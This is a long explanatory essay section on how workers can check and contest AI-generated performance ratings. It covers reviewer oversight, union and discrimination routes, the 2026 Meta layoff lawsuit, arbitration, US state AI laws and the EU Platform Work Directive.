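### What a reviewer needs to catch errors

A reviewer needs evidence the model didn't have. The customer support agent's manager would find the problem in the first draft within minutes if given the results for each type of ticket, but could never find it from the yearly totals alone.

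Time does matter when the reviewer has to read the work itself. Reading all of the agent's 900 tickets at two minutes each would take 30 hours. A random sample of 30 would take one hour, and if ticket scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the sample's average would have a standard error of about 3 points. With that sample, a reviewer could catch a large error in the model's average but not a small one.

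Employers can also choose which decisions to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by how much bias seemed to have affected each one. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6 percent for a random sample of the same size. But a ranking by bias would not identify someone whose rating was wrong because of a missing file. For performance ratings, an employer could also review cases close to a cut point and cases in which repeated runs of the model gave different ratings.

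Reviewers must also have the authority to override the score, and must not be penalized for doing so. Houston judged its principals partly by whether enough teachers with low scores left, which gave principals a reason not to defend those teachers. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide both by listing grounds for an override, such as missing records or unusually difficult work, and by telling managers what later reviews found.

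Finally, the employer needs to record each time a reviewer overrides a rating, and why. Uber might have defended itself better with figures showing how often its risk team had cleared a driver the software had flagged. But a low override rate could mean either that the ratings are good or that reviewers aren't checking them. To find out, an employer could add test files with known mistakes, such as another employee's complaint or a wrong total, and remove them before they affect anyone. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 such files, their approval of real files does little to protect employees.

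## How a worker can contest an AI rating

If a manager approves a wrong rating, the worker usually has to start the challenge. The customer support agent described earlier, whose draft review left out how many refund disputes the agent had handled, has a strong factual case but would have no legal claim in most of the United States. A worker's options depend on the employer, any union contract, the state and whether the error is connected to something the law protects, such as medical leave.

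### Asking the employer

Any worker can ask for a correction, but no general US law requires a private employer to hear an appeal against a performance rating. The employer decides what the worker must show, who reviews the appeal and whether to change the rating.

A specific request is more likely to succeed than a general complaint. The manager may just reread the same draft if a support agent says only that the review is unfair. If the agent points out how many of the tickets were refund disputes, the manager can check the number in minutes and rerun the model with the missing figures. The agent should also ask the employer to save the original prompt, records and output, because a later rerun might use a different version of the model.

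Some states give workers access to part of this evidence. California employees can inspect and copy personnel records about their performance, normally within 30 days of asking. Illinois employees can see records used to decide promotion, pay or discharge if their employer has at least five employees. If the employer and employee can't agree on a correction, the employee can add a written statement to the file. It is less clear whether a prompt or a discarded draft counts as a personnel record.

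Workers have more protection when they complain together than when one complains alone. The National Labor Relations Act forbids private employers to punish most non-supervisory employees for acting together over working conditions, even if they have no union. The Act doesn't require the employer to correct the rating.

### A union grievance

A union contract can give workers an enforceable right to appeal. The worker or union files a grievance, which one or more levels of management review. If they reject it, the union can usually take it to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom both sides have agreed to use. The union normally decides which cases to arbitrate, so it can turn down a worker who has a good argument. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, compared with about a third of public employees.

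The contract determines what the union must show. If it requires just cause for dismissal, the employer typically has to prove that the worker's performance justified it. In the earlier example of 400 employees, only 12 of the 50 the model labelled inadequate were, so the label alone would be poor proof. But some contracts let workers challenge only how a manager carried out an evaluation, not the rating itself.

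The union can also get evidence that a lone worker can't. Federal labour law requires private employers to give unions information relevant to a grievance, which could include the model's instructions, the records it used and colleagues' ratings. But the Supreme Court limited this duty in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), where a union wanted the questions, answer sheets and scores from an aptitude test that ten employees had failed. The Court held that the company didn't have to give the test directly to the union, because a leak could ruin it, and didn't have to reveal employees' scores without their consent. The company had been willing to show the test to a psychologist chosen by the union.

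An employer could object to disclosing its prompt because a worker who knew which phrases raised the score could add them to every reply. Letting the union's expert inspect the prompt and rerun the rating would address most of that concern. If the union wins, the arbitrator can typically order the employer to remove the rating, reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.

### When a wrong rating is discrimination

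Workers without a union can sue if the rating discriminated against them on a legally protected ground, such as race or disability. They may argue that the employer treated them worse because of it. They may also argue disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The employer must then justify the practice as job-related and necessary. Even if it does, the workers can win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

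A worker claiming discrimination must show more than an inaccurate rating. Suppose an AI review of a support agent ignores how hard the agent's cases were. If supervisors assign the hardest cases to whoever is best at them, the review may be badly wrong without being discriminatory. If they assign those cases mostly to older agents, ignoring difficulty could support an age discrimination claim.

Under the Family and Medical Leave Act, an employer can't count protected leave against a worker. If two programmers each complete ten tasks a week, but one works 48 weeks and the other works 36 and takes 12 weeks of leave, they finish 480 and 360 tasks. A system that rates them by yearly output scores the second programmer 25 percent lower, although they worked equally fast. The law firm Holland & Hart describes this as the basic theory of a lawsuit against Meta.

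Successful plaintiffs can recover lost pay and sometimes their jobs. Under the leave law, they usually receive double the lost pay unless the employer acted in good faith. For most race, sex and disability claims, a worker must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but workers can still bring such claims themselves.

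### The Meta layoffs

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its workforce. Twenty-six current and former employees sued it anonymously on July 13 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They alleged that Meta had used AI systems to select people for dismissal in a way that penalised those with disabilities or on medical, parental or family leave.

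The complaint over Meta's layoffs describes a "constellation" of systems. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists Metamate, an internal language-model assistant, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents. The plaintiffs also pointed to AI-assisted performance reviews, dashboards of how much each person used AI, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and browsing. They said the systems kept scoring people during approved leave. According to FindLaw, they argued that nobody could build up these metrics while on leave. One plaintiff alleged that her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap instead of excluding it.

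Meta denied this. Linh Doan, a human resources director, declared that business leaders had made the selections using job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan said AI had made none of the selections and that leave and disability had played no part. Meta also denied considering employees' AI usage when reviewing performance or choosing whom to dismiss.

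Both accounts could be partly true. Past performance ratings are on Doan's list, so if AI influenced those ratings, it could have affected the layoffs even though people chose every name. To find out, someone would have to examine how managers produced the ratings as well as how they made the final layoff list.

On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the terminations due to begin on July 22. He wrote that the plaintiffs lacked evidence of how Meta had chosen whom to terminate because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner's analysis for Reuters, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...*, reports that Orrick felt obliged to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it.

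The plaintiffs persuaded Orrick that their case raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing they would probably win. But an emergency order also requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later ruling can't repair. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick found that arbitration could make up for lost health insurance, leave and unvested shares, and for the loss of a chance to undo the layoffs. So better evidence about the AI systems probably wouldn't have been enough to win the order.

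Harm to immigration status was the possible exception. Four plaintiffs held work visas sponsored by Meta and had up to 60 days after losing their jobs to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain by July 23 why it had selected those four.

Orrick left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction, which would have put the plaintiffs back in their jobs until arbitrators decided their cases. Meta opposed the injunction on August 10, arguing that the plaintiffs could seek every form of relief in the arbitrations they had already started, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At the August 24 hearing, Orrick said he was unlikely to grant the injunction because the record didn't persuade him that the plaintiffs would probably win. He also said the claims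 seemed better suited to arbitration, where the plaintiffs could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026).

### What arbitration changes

The Meta employees had agreed to arbitrate workplace disputes as a condition of their jobs. The employer writes this kind of agreement and the worker brings an individual claim, whereas in union arbitration a union negotiates the procedure and represents the worker. Wiessner reports that most US workers have agreements like the Meta employees', which keep them from joining a class action or going before a jury.

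The Meta agreements let either side ask a court for a temporary order to prevent irreversible harm. Companies usually use this exception to arbitration to protect trade secrets or stop former staff from poaching clients. It does little for most dismissed workers, because an arbitrator can award back pay, which courts generally treat as an adequate remedy for losing a job.

An arbitrator applies the same discrimination laws as a court and can order the employer to produce documents. Orrick wrote that such discovery would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. But discovery is often narrower than in court, and the process is confidential. Christine Webber, a plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Wiessner, said a worker who proved a system discriminatory would have no way to share the finding with other employees.

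This is a serious obstacle to a claim about a scoring system, because most of the evidence is in the pattern across the workforce. The 26 plaintiffs' cases alone can't establish a pattern. If 5 percent of Meta's employees had taken protected leave, about 400 of the 8,000 people laid off would have taken it even if leave had played no part in the decisions.

To show a disparity, they would need layoff rates for comparable people who did and didn't take leave. Suppose a division of 1,000 lays off 100 people, and 50 of the 1,000 had taken leave. If leave makes no difference, we would expect about five of those 50 to lose their jobs. If 12 do, their layoff rate is 24 percent, compared with about 9 percent for everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Meta could still argue that other differences between the groups explain it.

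Federal law already requires a similar disclosure about age. If an employer wants people in a group layoff to waive age-discrimination claims, it must give them the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept. It doesn't have to give them the same information about leave or disability.

Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer interviewed by Black (2026) in *'Wave of the Future'*, expects arbitrators to decide these cases confidentially, and expects their decisions to have little value as precedent even if the workers win. Other employees could therefore face the same system and have to gather the same evidence again.

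### What Houston's teachers could prove

Houston's school district listed low value-added scores in its policy as a reason for not renewing a contract, so teachers did not have to prove that an algorithm had rated them. Their lawyers could also question district officials under oath, and their expert, Jesse Rothstein, saw some of the computer code.

The Meta plaintiffs had little of this, partly because their case was so new. Orrick ruled four days after they sued, before discovery, whereas the Houston ruling came three years after the teachers sued. If the teachers had asked for an emergency order in their first week, they would have had the district's published policy but not Rothstein's analysis.

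A private company can keep its selection rules internal, and public-records laws generally don't apply to it. The Meta plaintiffs' lawyers said the company held "virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former employees to contact them. If an arbitrator lets the plaintiffs see the scores and instructions, they could learn more about the method than the Houston teachers ever did, but they might not be allowed to publish what they learn.

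California's civil rights rules on automated decision systems, which took effect on October 1, 2025, should help preserve such evidence by requiring employers to keep relevant data from these systems for at least four years. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* discusses the rules in connection with the Meta case. This requirement doesn't entitle a worker to see the data, but an employer that deletes it will find its decisions harder to defend.

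### Whether the software supplier is liable

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, which supplied the screening software, instead of the employers that rejected them. They allege that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, the employers had delegated part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants to Workday's software. Lin didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

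The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose model determines who gets promoted or dismissed, but it would be weaker for one whose software only corrects a manager's grammar. Suing the supplier could also give workers access to results from many employers.

Wiessner points out that arbitration isn't an issue in the Workday case, because the applicants had no agreement with the company. But employees' arbitration agreements can also cover claims against the employer's agents, so arguing that a supplier is liable as the employer's agent might let the supplier insist on arbitration. That argument also doesn't help when an employer builds its own tools, as the Meta plaintiffs allege their employer did.

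### Rights under state law

Three states have gone further than general discrimination law, but workers could use only some of the resulting rights in December 2026.

| | Illinois | California privacy rules | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026, but current users have until January 1, 2027 to comply | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice | That the employer uses AI for decisions such as promotion or discharge | Before the employer uses the technology for a covered decision | Before use, and again after an adverse decision |
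| Correction | None in the AI law | Inaccurate personal information; this right already applies | Factually incorrect personal data |
| Human review | None | An appeal, if the employer doesn't let the worker opt out | On request after an adverse decision |
| Enforcement | The worker can file a state complaint and later sue | State officials | Attorney general |

The Illinois law is narrow but already in force. It forbids employers, including public ones, to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers in effect, even unintentionally, and requires them to give notice when they use AI. Under it, the support agent could learn that AI had been involved but could not demand an explanation or a review of the rating.

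California's privacy rules cover for-profit companies above certain size thresholds, so they don't help a public schoolteacher. They also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a manager understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result, the rules don't apply. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

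Colorado's law covers more of the decisions that people make with AI, because it applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its definition of a consumer includes employees, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must describe in plain language what the technology did, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The worker can then ask for the data, correct factual errors and request meaningful human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces something, such as pay, so a poor rating with no such effect probably doesn't qualify.

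The figures in the first draft were incomplete, not false, so a right to correct data wouldn't solve the support agent's problem. The rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026 come closer to a remedy. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, they would require employers to give the principal reasons for a decision and reveal any scores, inferences or missing information that led to it.

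Under the same proposal, an employer would have 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the employer would have to record the evidence and reasons for the result and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome during the review. Keeping a job during the review could matter more to a worker than winning an appeal six months after dismissal. The reviewer would have to be independent and have the authority to override the outcome, according to another law firm, Ogletree Deakins.

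The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that under the proposal, an employer that can't explain how the AI influenced a decision would violate the disclosure requirement. A supplier's refusal to reveal the principal reasons would not excuse the employer, so it would have to stop using the tool for such decisions. The proposal resembles the Houston court's view that a district can't rely on a supplier's secrets to deny its employees' rights, but it would also apply to private employers.

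The proposal also has a large exception for tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. Many performance-review tools do just that. The first draft of the support agent's review described the agent as slow, which is arguably a judgement rather than a summary, but an employer could dispute this.

Workers will also depend on the state to enforce these rights. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the Colorado act gives individuals no right to sue and requires human review only where commercially reasonable. A worker whose employer ignores a request can complain to the attorney general but can't use the act to get a job back.

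### Delay, repeal and federal pressure

Colorado's new law replaced one that never took effect. The 2024 Colorado AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to June 30. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The Colorado Department of Law scheduled a public hearing on the proposed rules for October 26 (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026), and the attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt them. A pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law again (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

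The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published its own proposal.

An executive order can't cancel a state statute. Congress can override state law, and a court can strike it down, but neither had done so by June 2026, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The federal campaign may still have had an effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links it to the concerns about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its law.

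### Platform workers in the European Union

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers people who work through digital platforms that use automated systems to organise the work, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. Its rules on algorithms protect many self-employed people as well as employees. An office worker at a bank that uses a language model for appraisals isn't covered and has to rely on general data protection and AI law.

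The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor or evaluate them. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

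Under the directive, a court can also order a platform to disclose relevant evidence even if it is confidential, while protecting it from wider release. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine the systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for the expert.

These rights depend on national law. If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into its law, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The courier can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive or, in some cases, seek damages from the state.

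### A Houston-type claim

Public employees with a property interest in their jobs could still bring a due process claim like the Houston teachers'. These include tenured teachers, many permanent civil servants and people whose fixed-term contracts haven't ended. Other public employees might be entitled to a hearing to clear their names if the employer publicly accuses them of something disgraceful when dismissing them, but a low performance score would rarely count as such an accusation.

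The employee would have to show that the rating threatened their job. A lower bonus may not be enough, as it wasn't for the Knox County teachers. The employee would also have to show that the employer relied on the rating and that the hearing offered no meaningful way to test it. Useful evidence would include missing prompts or records, a withdrawn model, a refusal to rerun the file, or reruns that produced different ratings. The employee could get some of this evidence through discovery and public-records requests.

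Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the employee could then argue that an inexpensive safeguard would prevent serious mistakes. If a test on 400 people showed that 38 of 50 low ratings were wrong, a second review of those 50 would be easy to justify. The Houston teachers had no comparable figure for how often their ratings were miscalculated.

The public employer would probably answer that a language-model rating is only an opinion. Nobody can recalculate a principal's judgement of a lesson either, and due process has never required that. If the principal watched the lesson, formed a view and used a model to polish the wording, the teacher can cross-examine the principal, and the Houston reasoning adds little. The argument fails if the principal adopted the model's score without looking at the teaching, because the principal then can't explain the judgement and the teacher can't cross-examine the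 model.

Judge Smith considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method. That standard is also harder to apply to a language model's ratings. They can differ between runs without any malfunction, so repeating the rating can't establish which is right. A court might decide that this makes independent testing more important, or that the employer should instead prove its case from the employee's work itself.

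What an employee needs to contest an AI rating depends on how the employer used the AI. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte encourages managers to draft appraisals with AI, and state law allows career state employees to be dismissed for disciplinary reasons only for just cause. If a draft included missed deadlines that never happened, the employee could disprove them at an ordinary hearing with dated emails, without access to the software. But if a university dismissed someone because a model had scored a year's work at 41 out of 100, the employee would need to know what material the model was given and how it produced the score.

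Courts outside the Fifth Circuit don't have to follow *Banks*, the drug-test precedent. Even within the circuit, an employer could strengthen its defence by saving the file and paying for an independent rerun. If the employee wins, a court can order a new hearing or forbid the employer to use a score that can't be checked. But under *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), if the employer proves that a fair hearing would have led to the same dismissal, the employee may receive only nominal damages, such as one dollar, unless the unfair procedure itself caused harm.
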